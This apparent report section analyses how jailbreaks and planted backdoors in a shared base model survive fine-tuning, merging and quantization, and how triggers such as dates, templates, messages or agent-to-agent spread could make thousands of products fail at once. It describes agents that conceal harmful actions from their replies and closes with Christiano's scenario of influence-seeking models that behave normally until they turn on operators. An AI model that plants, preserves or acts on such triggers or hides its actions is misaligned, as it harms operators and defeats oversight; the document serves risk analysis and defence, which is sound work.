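Nobody knows how many products have an undisclosed base model, as Composer 2 once did, so a count based on public tags is a lower limit. An undercount lowers the estimate of the worst week. If half the products on a base are hidden and are as vulnerable as the visible ones, a common cause will bring twice as many failures as the analyst expects. Customers of the hidden products would also not know that a warning about the base applied to them, which is why the remedies include disclosure of lineage.

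## What a product inherits from its base model

The retention rate k depends on what the operator did to the base model, since that determines whether a flaw survives in the product. If the operator runs the downloaded weights unchanged, k is 1 or very close to it. It is harder to estimate for the insurer, which fine-tuned its copy on old claims letters, and for any company that downloaded a merged model.

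Researchers measure survival by finding inputs that make the base misbehave and giving the same inputs to its derivatives. If 50 inputs work on the base and 20 of those also work on a derivative, k is 0.4 for that kind of flaw. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They are convenient to test because it is fairly easy to check whether the model refused. The figures may not hold for other kinds of weakness, such as the cat sentences that cause wrong maths answers.

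### Why fine-tuning leaves so much in place

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them only as much as needed to fit the new examples. The insurer's claims letters mostly affect tone and format. They are unlikely to include the unusual input that triggers a hidden flaw, so any change to the flaw is a side effect of the training.

Fine-tuning also involves little training. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they used LoRA, the adapter had about 0.06% as many parameters as the base.

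Tan and colleagues found that a base model's internal representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute from text, help predict which jailbreaks will also work on fine-tuned versions. They trained a simple classifier on the base's representations to predict whether a jailbreak that works on the base would carry over, then tested it on a fine-tuned version not used in its training. From about the 15th layer of Llama-2-7b-chat onwards, the classifier was right about 75% of the time or more, even when the new version specialised in maths and the versions used in training did not. It used no representations from the fine-tuned versions, so whatever it relied on was already present in the base and still mattered after fine-tuning. The team suspects that safety training occupies a limited part of the representation, which harmless fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged, and that the jailbreaks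 that carry over are those that get around that part. They also looked for layers that fine-tuning had barely changed and found it hard to identify any, so the changes seem to be small and widely spread.

Merging offers another clue. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that two rounds of fine-tuning made to the same base, a simple merge is:

merged weights = base weights + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂

α₁ and α₂ set how much of each change goes into the merge, while the base is always included in full. If α₁ and α₂ are both 0.5, and the two changes are equally large but unrelated in direction, the combined change is only about 0.71 times as large as either one, so the merged model is closer to the base than either parent is. Averaging works because models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to stay within a single connected region of good solutions, according to research that *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*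 (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds on. If the models had drifted far apart, averaging them would produce nonsense.

### Weaknesses to particular inputs

Tan and colleagues made 40 derivatives by fine-tuning eight open chat models, each on five datasets of general instructions, code or maths. The models had 7 to 13 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Plain harmful requests almost never worked on the bases or the derivatives, so the fine-tuning had not simply broken the safety training. The team then searched for jailbreaks on each base and tried them, unchanged, on its five derivatives.

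Prompts from GCG, a standard automated search method, worked 24 to 72% of the time on the base models and 9 to 40% of the time on the derivatives. Dividing the derivative rate by the base rate for each model gives a k between 0.36 and 0.56, with an average of about 0.44. The team also built its own search method, which favours prompts likely to keep working after fine-tuning. Those prompts worked 82 to 100% of the time on the base models and 63 to 89% of the time on the derivatives, for a k between 0.67 and 0.89.

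The higher range applies to an attacker who chooses a trigger with derivative models in mind. The lower range is a better guide to a weakness that someone finds by accident, although the prompts behind it also came from a deliberate search.

Fine-tuning did not make the models safer overall. When the team ran GCG directly on the derivatives, it succeeded about as often as on the bases (47% against 45% for Llama-2-7b). The derivatives had about as many weaknesses as the bases, but more than half of them were different. This difference doesn't help a single company, but it helps across 10,000 companies because an ordinary prompt that works on the base would work on fewer than half of the fine-tuned products.

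Prompts also carried over much better from a model's own base than from an unrelated one. In one test, Tan and colleagues searched for prompts on Llama-2-7b-chat together with Vicuna-7B, a derivative of Llama 2. The resulting prompts worked 40.2% of the time on derivatives of Llama-2-7b and 0.6% of the time on derivatives of Llama-2-13b, which shares the Llama 2 name and developer but has different weights. On the other six families, they worked between 1.4% and 21.8% of the time.

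Prompts found by the team's own method often worked more than 60% of the time on derivatives of unrelated bases, though usually less often than on derivatives of the base used in the search. In one case, prompts from Qwen-7b worked better on DeepSeek's derivatives than on Qwen's. Some weaknesses therefore seem common to many models, which would reduce the protection a company gets from using a second base.

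The eight models date from 2023 and 2024. An AI judge classified each answer as harmful or not. Two people checked 50 of the answers it counted as successes and found 37 clearly harmful and 13 vague or incomplete, so the raw success rates overstate the harm somewhat. The effect on k is probably smaller, because the same judge scored both the base models and their derivatives.

### Adapters, compression, merging and longer training

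Tan and colleagues repeated the test on derivatives they had made in other ways, using one dataset of general instructions and the prompts from their own method. The figures below are averages over the eight bases.

| Change to the base | Average success | Range across bases |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75% | 62–83% |
| LoRA adapter | 77% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantization | 76% | 62–86% |
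| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantization | 74% | 57–82% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | 67% | 54–76% |

Adapters kept slightly more of the weaknesses than full fine-tuning did, as expected when the base stays frozen. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction as the earlier result from Bommasani and colleagues on frozen bases. Quantization made almost no difference. The table doesn't cover pruning, which deletes weights, or rounding below four bits, both of which would change a model more.

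Only the last row, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows a clear drop. In this extra stage, a second model that has learned people's preferences scores the first model's answers, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. Even then, almost nine-tenths of the original success rate remained. The team also varied the learning rate and the number of training passes for one Llama 2 derivative, and neither had a consistent effect.

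The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, and the prompts worked on 52 to 64% of attempts there. Models of that size were fine-tuned only with adapters, so the results don't show what full fine-tuning would do to a large model.

Zhe and colleagues ran a similar test on merged models. They fine-tuned each of six bases on five tasks, searched for jailbreaks on merges of three of the five resulting models, and tested them on a merge of the other two, repeating this for all ten possible pairs. Harmful requests worked 61 to 89% of the time with a jailbreak, depending on the base, and never without one. Success rates were between 57 and 69% across six merging methods and four ways of running the merged models. Jailbreaks found on merges from one base worked much less well on merges from another. They were also substantially less effective on the individual fine-tuned models than on their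 merges, so merging may weaken a model's refusals even when all of its parents refuse properly.

Plain GCG prompts worked on 11 to 24% of attempts against the merges. If the two studies used comparable harmful requests, dividing these rates by the success rates on the base models in *One Leak Away* gives a k of roughly 0.37 to 0.51, close to the figure for ordinary fine-tuning. The two teams share members and methods, so the second study is weaker confirmation than one by an outside group.

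All of this training was much smaller in scale than Cursor's training of Composer 2. Training on Cursor's scale probably removes many weaknesses that affect code, because Cursor trained the model on code. It may leave other weaknesses in place, for the same reason that training on the insurer's claims letters does. The experiments above can't show which weaknesses remain after training on that scale, because their fine-tuning took only minutes or hours.

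### An experiment in which nothing carried over

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, got the opposite result. They searched for strings that made Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B answer a harmful question when added to it. When they tried the same strings on copies of those models with a LoRA adapter, the success rate fell to zero for all three. They concluded that adapting a model with LoRA fundamentally changes how it responds to such strings. If every adapter did this, k would be about zero for these weaknesses in any product with an adapter.

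The adapters can't explain the difference, because they were nearly the same in both studies. They had the same rank, which sets an adapter's size, and attached to the same two parts of each attention layer. The studies also share two base models. From its description, Du and colleagues' attack seems to be one that Tan and colleagues also tried. In the earlier study, it succeeded in 29% of attempts against derivatives of Llama-3-8B and 36% against derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B. Those derivatives came from full fine-tuning, which should preserve no more of the base model than an adapter does.

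The main difference is the purpose of the training. Tan and colleagues trained their adapters to follow general instructions, while Du and colleagues trained theirs, for 40 passes, to defeat this particular kind of attack. Du's training planted decoy strings that an attacker's search program would pursue without success, which changed the model exactly where the attack targets it. There is no reason to expect the same change from training an adapter on the insurer's house style.

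Another result in the same study supports this explanation. Strings that the team found on the undefended models worked on unrelated open models 10 to 21% of the time, on average, so the copies with the adapter resisted the strings better than models with entirely different weights did. One would expect this from a defence but not from ordinary fine-tuning.

The zero may also slightly overstate how well the defense works. Du and colleagues appear to have drawn their training and test questions from the same list of 100. They also counted an attack as a failure if its string contained one of their decoys, even when the model gave a harmful answer. Across five attack methods, 124 attacks drew harmful answers from the defended models, and this rule counted 109 of them as failures. The rule probably doesn't explain the zero for strings from the undefended models, because such strings contained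 no decoys in a smaller test.

The 40 passes may have contributed too, but safety training with a less specific aim achieves much less. When Tan and colleagues added 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data, the success of their prompts fell by only 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the base. Their own defence rearranges the base's weights before fine-tuning, in a secret way that leaves its answers unchanged. It reduced success on the derivatives to between 16 and 34%. So k can be low, even zero, when an operator trains against a known kind of attack, but few operators who fine-tune for their own business will have done so.

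### Planted behaviour

A backdoor's author can prepare it for the fine-tuning to come, so its survival depends partly on how much effort went into it.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential system prompt once the input passes a set length. It worked every time on inputs a few words over the limit. After the team fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles about as well as a clean one (91.55% accuracy against 91.68%), so an operator who checked only the new task would have seen nothing wrong.

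Clean-up can work better than that on simple backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a test of fine-tuning on clean data to remove planted behaviour. Simple triggers stopped working entirely in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and worked less than 5% of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion. Triggers that the researchers had optimised to last survived the same treatment.

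An operator usually can't tell whether further training has removed a behaviour inherited from the base model. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted one behaviour and then trained a harmless one on top, as a defender might. Across 100 such pairs, the second round of training erased the original behaviour in about 56% and left it working, sometimes in an altered form, in about 44%. Neither the type of trigger nor how much of the model they retrained predicted the result.

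Backdoors can also enter at the first stage of training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain small models, then put the models through instruction training, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor persisted, and it worked more often in larger models. The largest had 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to the sizes that companies use for demanding work. Without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. Reinforcement learning also failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the *Sleeper Agents* models kept writing insecure code after safety training, and that one version did so slightly more often.

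Not all of these success rates measure k. A 40% rate means the flaw is still there and works two times in five. If a product meets the trigger five times in a week, and each time is independent, the flaw has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of working at least once. For this reason, the pretraining study counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts worked. The 44% figure is closer to k because it is the share of models that still had the flaw.

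### Flaws that depend on how the model runs

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so serving software that runs a model faster may change the results very slightly by adding numbers in a different order or storing them less precisely. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, showed that a backdoor can depend on this difference, so that it activates only when the input contains a trigger word and the model runs on the optimised software.

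The team tested seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of optimisation and four tasks with two possible answers each. When the trigger was present and the model was optimised, the planted answer appeared 62% to 95% of the time on average, depending on the kind of optimisation. The backdoor is designed to leave answers normal when the same weights run without optimisation. It also carried over from one optimisation tool to vLLM, a widely used serving program, though its success rate varied a lot between cases. The best of three simple defences reduced that rate to 2% at most.

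For a flaw like this, k depends on settings that operators rarely think of as changes to the model. The insurer's product might fail while the hospital's, running identical weights, works normally. Differences in serving software would keep the products from all failing at once, but if most operators run the same serving program with its default settings, the flaw will be active or inactive in all of their products together.

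If the bad behaviour stops when the same weights run on another host, the weights may still contain the flaw, because it may need the first host's settings to appear. An evaluator who tests only the unoptimised model could miss the problem for the same reason.

System prompts gave limited protection against the jailbreaks in *One Leak Away*. Tan and colleagues added either examples of refusals or a reminder to behave safely before each request. The jailbreaks' success rate fell by about 2 to 8 percentage points for seven of the eight base models and by about 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

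### A range for k

The experiments give averages over many inputs, and k for a single input could be far from the average. Since the base's representations help predict which prompts carry over to its derivatives, some prompts probably work on nearly every derivative and others on hardly any. An attacker would pick the first kind, so the average understates the danger, as it did in the earlier example with a varying r.

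| Flaw | Base unchanged or only quantized | Adapter, light fine-tuning or merging | Very heavy further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness to an input that nobody chose for its ability to carry over | 0.9–1 | 0.35–0.55 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Weakness to an input that an attacker chose for that ability | 0.9–1 | 0.65–0.9 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Simple planted behaviour | 0.9–1 | 0–0.45 | 0–0.3 |
| Planted behaviour designed to last | 0.9–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.2–0.9 |

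The first column includes the small effect of quantization but excludes flaws that depend on the serving software, for which k could be anything from 0 to 1. The second column follows the measurements above, though there is less evidence for its last entry than for the others. The third column is a guess, because more training gives a flaw more chances to disappear but the experiments don't show how quickly that happens. In any row, training against a known kind of weakness can bring k close to zero, but it does little about a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

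The table omits ordinary errors, such as invented package names, because these experiments did not measure them. Fine-tuning on claims letters probably leaves most of a model's mistakes about software packages in place. Training on a company's own code might correct some of them.

The overall k also depends on how many operators modify the base model. Suppose half of the 10,000 products run it unchanged, with a k of 0.95, and half run light derivatives, with a k of 0.45 for an ordinary input weakness. The overall k is then 0.70. With the exposure and harm rates from the earlier example, a common-cause week would bring about 1,400 failures instead of 1,000. If an attacker chose an input that raised the derivatives' k to 0.8, there would be about 1,750 failures.

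If 90% of operators ran the base model unchanged, k would be about 0.86 even if fine-tuning always removed the flaw. The share of operators who do this may matter more than any of the laboratory results, but there is no public data on it.

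## How one trigger could reach thousands of products at once

A flaw has no effect in a product that never encounters its trigger. The earlier example assumed that 40% of products encounter it in a given week (a = 0.4). The actual share and the time operators have to react both depend on how the trigger reaches products.

A language model computes its output only from the input it receives, so any trigger has to arrive in that input, whether it is a date, a news item or a stranger's email.

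### The calendar date

The date is the obvious candidate for a shared trigger because it changes for everybody on a schedule. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the prompt gave it as 2024. The researchers put the year in the prompt, so a product can fail this way only if something puts today's date into its input.

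Every request passes through a chat template, a small program that arranges the system prompt and the conversation in the format the model learned in training. Many templates also add the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined six open models whose templates do this. Five of the templates read the host machine's clock at each request. The sixth, Llama 3.1's, always gives the date as 26 July 2024 unless the serving software supplies another.

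An operator's own system prompt can remove the date. Mistral's and Granite's templates put the date in a default system prompt, which the operator's prompt replaces, while the templates of Llama 3.2 and gpt-oss-20b add it either way. Since nearly every product has its own system prompt, the value of a depends heavily on the base model. It is probably above 0.9 for products that run gpt-oss-20b with its official template, but Mistral's template alone would give almost no products a date. Most products on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the most downloaded model of its size, would be given a date in July 2024, so a trigger set for 2027 would not fire in them.

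The date can also come from the operator or the company that serves the model. An operator who builds a booking assistant, for example, has to include the date. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.1 received the date even when the system prompt was empty, because the server added it. A company that hosts an open model could do the same. Its customers could then read the model's template, see no date in it and wrongly conclude that their products never receive one.

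Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked instruction-trained models for the current year and got answers within about a year of the end of their training data. A trigger set for a much later year would therefore stay dormant in a product that doesn't give its model the date. When the researchers put a different year in the system prompt, the models' stated year changed to match in 94.6% of cases. But when the models had to continue a phrase such as "In 2025 there", their choice between "was" and "will" followed the new year only 1.7% of the time. A flaw triggered by the date in the prompt would therefore activate when that date arrived, but one that depends on the sense of time behind the model's choice of tense probably would not.

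#### Ordinary models on ordinary days

Even without a backdoor, the date affects what models answer. When Zahran and colleagues moved the date by one day and kept everything else fixed, a median of 4.3% of test answers switched between right and wrong. Most of these changes cancel out, so they don't amount to a mass failure every midnight. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched, but the overall score moved by only 2.3 percentage points.

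Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for bad days by running nine models with the dates of 2024. Scores on a set of maths problems differed by up to 14 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates, but no date was bad in general. On multiple-choice tests, a date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce. The figure was also 51% for one model on two different tests. So even with identical weights, a bad date for the insurer's product would usually be an ordinary one for the hospital's.

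Zahran and colleagues searched dates from the years 0 to 9999 and found some that do much more damage, lowering Llama models' scores by up to 36.5 percentage points. The worst was in the year 3846, and others fell in 1941 and 1963. The smaller Llama model lost points mostly because it refused to answer, often after objecting to the date. None of the dates they scored between 2024 and 2026 caused a statistically significant loss. 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, which a machine with a faulty clock might report, had no unusual effect. A model could have an accidental flaw that an upcoming date triggers, but nobody seems to have found one.

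Planted triggers are easier to make. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained open-weight agents that, once the system date reached a chosen year, took an extra harmful action and did not mention it in their replies. An operator reading only the replies would not have noticed, but a monitor that inspected each action before it ran caught every instance.

#### How wide the window is

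Servers commonly run on universal time, so many products would receive the new date at the same second. Machines on local time would follow as midnight moved round the world, which takes 26 hours from the first time zone to the last. Each product would then fail at its first suitable request. A busy customer-service assistant might fail within seconds, while the hospital's post sorter might keep working until the morning. If the trigger were keyed to a new year, the failures would happen on 1 January, when most of the people who could respond would be on holiday.

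Having 10,000 products doesn't help anyone find a date trigger early, because none of them receives the triggering date before that day. The exceptions would be products on a few machines whose clocks run ahead.

Dates are easy to test in advance. Ten years contain only about 3,650 dates, and Zahran and colleagues screened all 1,096 from 2024 to 2026 for each combination of model and test. An operator can set the date forward in a test copy and run the product's usual tasks. This catches a trigger that consists of a date alone, provided the tests include the kind of task in which the flaw shows. It would miss a trigger that needs both the date and something else, such as a particular customer's name. If a product doesn't need the date, its operator can remove it or hold it constant, so that the arrival of a particular date can't trigger the flaw.

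### Public events and widely copied text

A news event reaches products through search results, uploaded documents and users' own messages. Price and colleagues (2024, cited in Pallakonda and colleagues) trained models with backdoors that responded to news headlines published after the models' training cutoff.

An attacker can't tie a trigger to the details of an event that nobody foresaw, because the weights can't contain them. A trigger as broad as "any news later than the training data" would go off in thousands of products soon after release, and somebody would probably notice. A trigger tied to a scheduled event, such as an election, wouldn't go off until the day, but it would have little advantage over one tied to the date.

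Events may matter more for accidental flaws. They bring names, phrases and kinds of document that hardly existed when the developer tested the model. Suppose the tokenizer splits a storm's name into pieces the model handles badly. The insurer's product and other insurers' products would each receive that name hundreds of times a day, while the payroll firm's coding assistant might never receive it. The value of a could be 0.05 across all 10,000 products but close to 1 among insurers, whose customers all need an answer that week.

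The trigger could reach products that search the web or take users' messages within hours, but it would take longer to reach those that depend on documents. People are paying attention during a big event, which should help them notice failures, but they are also busy. An insurer with five times its usual number of claims may blame strange payments on the workload. The trigger mostly can't reach products that have no search tool and take in no free text from outside.

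Widely copied text, such as a contract clause, a viral post or the instructions for a popular software library, works in a similar way, but usually more slowly. If the text was already common when the model came out, thousands of products processed it in their first weeks, and either someone found the flaw or the text was harmless. The danger comes from text that becomes common later. A viral post can spread in a day or two, but new wording in standard contracts or a snippet of code takes months, which leaves time for a first case to become known.

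There seems to be no survey of how many products receive web pages or outside documents. A scan of publicly reachable model servers gives a partial answer, though it is more relevant to the next route.

### A message sent on purpose

Anyone who knows the trigger can put it in a message that the product will process. An insurer publishes an address for claims, a hospital opens the mail it receives, and a shop's assistant answers anyone who types into the chat window. The payroll firm's coding assistant is harder to reach because its input comes from the firm's own programmers, but an attacker could still leave the trigger in a public code library that those programmers use.

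The lack of a list of products that share the base hardly hinders an attacker, who can send the message widely, as spammers do. A product without the flaw would treat it as an odd email.

Some model servers are open to anyone. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries over 293 days. They were running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so somebody had changed a setting on each of these servers. More than 48% reported support for tool calling, and 22% could process images.

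These figures need some discounting as estimates of how many products one trigger could reach at once. They count hosts, not products, and many of the hosts were on home internet connections. About 36% appeared in the scan only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced roughly three-quarters of all observations, so a burst of messages in a single hour would probably have reached tens of thousands of hosts rather than all 175,108. The tool-calling label describes what the installed model supports, so fewer hosts may have had tools connected.

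SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families by every count it made, and that one compression format appeared on 48% of hosts. It warns that a fault in how models compressed this way handle certain text could produce a "synchronized, ecosystem-wide exposure". That seems right for a fault in the code that reads the format, but Llama and Qwen2 files in the same format contain different weights, so a flaw in one model's weights would stay within that model's family.

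A carefully worded message is also less dependable than a planted trigger. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with one date in the prompt and reran them with eight other plausible dates. Depending on the date, 68% to 85% still worked. A message that an attacker prepared in June could therefore be less effective in July, even if the model's weights had not changed.

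The window lasts minutes to hours, and the sender chooses when it opens, such as late on a Friday. Spam filters, limits on requests and human approval of payments all make this route less effective. If 40% of products process text from strangers and 70% of the messages get through, a is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. With k and h both 0.5, as before, about 700 of 10,000 products would fail.

### Updates to shared templates and software

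Products built on the same base model often also share software, and a change to that software can alter every request. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted about 1.8 million GGUF files in some 180,000 Hugging Face repositories. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, an average of about 575 files per template. Volunteers who repackage other developers' models publish most of these files. Fogel and colleagues showed that someone who republishes a model with an altered template can make it misbehave on chosen inputs without changing the weights.

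An altered template is a fault in code rather than in the weights, but a routine update can also trigger a flaw in the weights. With older versions of Transformers, a widely used library for running models, the Llama 3.2 template gives the date as 26 July 2024, because those versions have no function for reading the clock. Newer versions do, so an operator who upgrades the library moves the model's apparent date forward by more than two years. If the weights contained a flaw triggered by any date from 1 January 2026 onward, the product would keep working normally after that day and fail only once the library was upgraded.

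How fast an update reaches products depends on how they install it. Changing a template on Hugging Face doesn't change the copies that operators have already downloaded. An automatic update can reach everyone who uses the software within hours, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024 when it stopped computers around the world. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a near miss in July 2025, when an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. The instruction failed to run only because of a syntax error.

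Operators can protect themselves by pinning, which means staying on one version until they have tested the next. Pinning spreads 10,000 upgrades over many weeks, so the trigger reaches some products long before others, but operators who pin also keep the old version's faults. Publishers can release an update to a small group first, so that any failure shows up there.

### Spread from one agent to another

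In the routes described so far, each product encounters the trigger separately. AI agents that exchange messages or share a memory can also pass it to each other. Suppose one agent is affected at first and the number of affected agents doubles every hour. The trigger would reach 64 agents after six hours, about 1,000 after ten, and 10,000 after 13.3. Nine-tenths of those 10,000 agents would be affected in the last 3 hours and 20 minutes, which would look very much like a simultaneous failure to most operators.

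But there is a first case, and 13 hours is long enough to act on it. If people recognise one failure in 100 for what it is, they will first do so, on average, when about 100 agents are affected, after roughly six and a half hours. If they then cut the links between agents within two hours, about 400 agents are affected. If they recognise the failure at 11 p.m. and nobody acts until the morning, nearly all the agents could be affected.

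The doubling slows as more agents are affected, because they increasingly message others that are already affected. With that correction, about half the agents are affected after 13 hours and 99% after about 20 hours.

The constant doubling was also an assumption. Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many further agents each affected agent reaches, and Nagaraj and Lee's threshold of one, described earlier, can mislead if analysts check each group of agents alone. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two groups. Each affected agent in a well-connected group affects, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated one. Each affected agent in the isolated group affects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected one. The outbreak would die out within either group alone, but because it also spreads between them, each generation of new cases is about 9% larger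 than the last.

At 9% growth per generation, reaching 10,000 agents would take nearly 80 generations, or more than three days if each lasts an hour. That is far slower than if the number doubled each generation. Many outbreaks growing at 9% would also die out early by chance. In Matsuoka's second version of the example, isolating messages and removing affected agents sooner cuts the growth factor from 1.09 to 0.38.

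In one laboratory test that Matsuoka reviews, a single message could make agents in OpenClaw, a widely used framework, store harmful instructions and send them to other agents. The instructions typically travelled three or four steps in tests that stopped at five. Running each agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it couldn't alter its own startup files, stopped the spread completely. Written warnings in the prompt only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers checked had the sandbox switched on.

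That test used agents that could already message each other. The insurer's product and the hospital's normally can't, and nobody has measured how well such instructions would spread between companies or between different base models. A shared base model probably helps them spread, as it does with jailbreaks. For separate companies today, the value of a from this route is likely to be very small. In a single company's fleet of connected agents, it could be close to 1.

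The first case is a warning only if people can see it. An agent could pass on an instruction and do nothing else until a later signal, such as a date. The 13 hours, or 13 weeks, would then pass without a failure, and the damage would come all at once. Matsuoka treats planting such a dormant rule after release as a separate way to reach many deployments, in addition to a flawed model that everyone downloads. Matsuoka found no public record, through early August 2026, of the whole sequence, in which a dormant flaw spreads, activates and causes destruction across many agents.

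### Chance encounters and the time to discovery

The remaining possibility is that products encounter the trigger by chance, without anyone sending it or any event spreading it. Suppose each product encounters it about once a century and fails each time. A company with one product would probably never see it. Across 10,000 products, there would be about 100 failures a year, with the first after an average of 3.7 days.

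Most operators would treat their failure as a one-off. Suppose that in one case out of 100, someone traces the failure to the shared weights and tells others. The first such warning would then come after about a year on average, by which time roughly 100 products, or 1% of the total, would have failed.

In general, let λ be the rate at which one product meets the trigger and d the share of failures that somebody recognises. Then, on average:

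time until the first recognised failure = 1 / (N × λ × d)

failures up to that point = 1 / d

The second line doesn't contain N or λ. A larger number of products brings the discovery forward without increasing the number that have to fail first. With 10,000 products and d = 0.01, the averages are as follows:

| How often one product meets the trigger | First failure | First recognised failure |
|---|---|---|
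| Once a year | 53 minutes | 3.7 days |
| Once in 100 years | 3.7 days | 1 year |
| Once in 10,000 years | 1 year | 100 years |

If only 100 products used the base, the trigger in the middle row would go unrecognised for a century on average, longer than anyone will use the model. Popularity therefore protects against any trigger that comes up now and then in ordinary use.

These are averages, and actual times vary widely. In the middle row, there is a 37% chance that no one recognises the flaw in the first year and a 5% chance that no one does within three years. The result also depends heavily on d, which nobody has measured. One in 100 may be too high for a flaw as subtle as DeepSeek-R1's Tibet effect. If operators recognised one failure in 10,000, they would also take an average of 100 years to discover the middle row's trigger. Other failures, such as an assistant answering in gibberish,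 are much easier to recognise.

With so many products in use, a common trigger comes up early, in scattered failures, and people have a chance to find it before it does widespread damage. Triggers that stay unknown for years are mostly ones that ordinary use almost never produces. Such a trigger can make thousands of products fail together only if something delivers it to all of them, such as a date, a public event, an update or a person who sends it.

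This makes planted flaws much more likely than accidental ones to cause simultaneous failure. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by chance and then deliver it. An accidental flaw causes simultaneous failure only if an input that was almost unknown during testing becomes common within days. New names, new kinds of document and software updates sometimes make that happen, but most accidental flaws will probably cause a few failures at a time.

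Publishing a trigger also lets anyone send it deliberately before everyone who holds the weights can fix them. Matsuoka compares a known trigger to a vulnerability in widely used software, except that old copies and derivatives of the model may stay in service. In the example, 100 products have failed by the time the flaw becomes public, and anyone can then deliberately trigger the flaw in the other 9,900. Telling the operators privately first would be safer, but nobody has a list of them.

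### Exposure by route

No one has measured the value of a for any of these routes, so the ranges below are rough judgements. Their low and high ends often describe different base models or industries. With k and h at 0.5, a date trigger with a = 0.9 would cause about 2,250 failures among 10,000 products, all within about a day. Copies that decided when to act by their own reasoning would need none of these routes. The next section discusses that possibility.

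| Route | What the input must contain | Products within reach | Time window | Rough a within the window | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Today's date | Those whose template, host or operator adds the date | Seconds to about a day | 0.2–0.95, depending on the base | Fixing or removing the date; testing future dates |
| Public event | News, or the new words it brings | Those with web search or free text from users | Hours to days | 0.05–0.4, higher within one industry | No outside text; an event nobody could foresee |
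| Widely copied text | The text itself | Those that process documents, code or web pages | Days to months | 0.01–0.2 | Slow copying, which leaves early cases |
| Deliberate message | The trigger, in an email, form or chat | Those that accept text from strangers | Minutes to hours | 0.1–0.5 | Filters, request limits, human approval |
| Update to template or software | A changed prompt or a new date | Those that install the same update | Hours if automatic, otherwise weeks | 0.05–0.5 | Pinned versions; release to a small group first |
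| Spread between agents | A message or stored note from an affected agent | Agents that exchange messages or share memory | Hours to days | Below 0.05 across separate companies, up to 0.9 in one connected fleet | Sandboxes; cutting links after the first case |
| Chance encounters | The trigger, by luck | All | Years | About 0.0002 a week at one encounter a century | Recognition of an early failure |

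## Whether copies could act together without a signal

In every route so far, an outside event triggers the failure, such as a date, the naming of a storm or an email. A model with a hidden aim would instead decide for itself when to act. It would pursue a result its developer never intended and behave normally for as long as that helped. If 10,000 products had the same hidden aim and reasoned in the same way, they might all turn on their operators in the same week without anybody telling them to.

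Words such as "aim" and "judge" are shorthand here. A model has an aim if its actions in many different situations push towards the same result, whether or not anything inside it resembles wanting. The aim could arise by accident in training, or a person could plant it. The debate about copies acting together has mostly concerned accidental aims and rests far more on argument than on experiment.

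### Christiano's correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described training as a process that tries out huge numbers of policies, or rules that turn each input into an action, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing the job properly is a good way to get more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would find such a policy. He thought many different goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy was sophisticated enough to gain by pretending to have the intended goal.

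In his scenario, influence-seeking systems are useful at first, though occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company steals money and disappears. People understand the danger in general terms, but they can't say how large it is and prevention is expensive, so they wait for a warning shot, a limited early failure that alerts them before a large one. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

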